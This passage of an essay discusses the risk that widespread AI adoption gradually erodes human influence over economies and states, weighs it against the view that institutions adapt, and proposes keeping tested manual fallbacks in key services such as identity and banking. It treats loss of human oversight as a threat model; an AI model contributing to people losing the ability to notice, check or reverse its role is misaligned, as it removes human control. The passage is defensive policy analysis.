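Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on them. Companies needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. People could also steer these systems directly by voting, buying or refusing to cooperate. As AI takes over more of the work, the dependence weakens. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, and those who refuse may lose out to competitors who don't. Changes in one system speed up changes in others. For example, companies that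 profit from AI can press for laws that favour it, and a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become permanent.

Their subject is much broader than web pages, but the reasoning also applies here. It implies that human paths will close in clusters, with a convincing business case for each closure, and that auditors and regulators will object less over time because they use agents too. Each closure also leaves fewer people who would notice the next one.

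The opposing view is that institutions will adapt, as they did to earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and human work to consist increasingly of controlling it. If they are right, demand for good supervision screens should grow, and companies will sell them. Some manual routes should also disappear, just as nobody now staffs telephone switchboards in case automatic exchanges fail. If 100 services each spent 600,000 a year on a screen that hardly anyone needed, that 60 million might do more good spent on auditors and independent records.

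This objection is right about many services, including the meeting rooms, but it is weaker as a general reassurance because institutions have to see a failure before they adapt to it. The Netherlands is an encouraging case. Nearly all Dutch voters used voting machines in 2006, when campaigners got hold of some and showed on television that they could tamper with them. By 2009 the whole country was voting on paper again. But the campaigners could take a machine apart and show people the result, while outsiders might have nothing to examine if an agent-only service gave slightly wrong answers. Paper voting was also easy to bring back, since it needs only pencils, ballot boxes and people who can count.

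Other fallbacks have proved harder to restore. The United States switched off Loran-C, a radio navigation system, in 2010 because GPS had made it seem unnecessary. In 2018 Congress called for a land-based backup for GPS's timing signals within two years, if the money was available. The government missed that deadline. The case shows that agreeing a fallback is needed does not ensure that it gets built, although Loran-C was not itself a human path.

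### Reopening one service when others have closed

Reopening a human path gets harder when services depend on one another. To pay an invoice by hand, a clerk might need the supplier's billing page, an identity service to log in, the order system, the payment service and the bank. If each of the five has a 90% chance of having a working human path, and the chances are independent, the clerk has a 59% chance of getting through all five. At 80% each, this falls to 33%. A company that checks only its own service will probably find a working path, and may not notice that the whole route often fails.

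Reopening times can also add up. If three services each need ten months and must reopen one after another, the last one opens after 30 months. Two services that depend on each other may be unable to restart without help. For example, the payment service may need a person to confirm a login through the identity service, while the identity service won't let anyone in until somebody pays its bill.

Electricity companies have a similar problem after a total blackout, because most power stations need electricity to start. Grid operators therefore pay a few stations to keep equipment that can start without outside power, and they test it. Requiring this of every station would cost far more.

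The same approach would answer much of the critics' objection about waste while protecting against the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A country could keep full human paths in the few services that people would need to restart the others, such as identity, banking and emergency communications, and drop them in many of the others. A company could keep one bank account that staff can operate at a counter and a printed list of its suppliers' bank details. Once a year, the clerks could pay ten real invoices that way, with every agent switched off.
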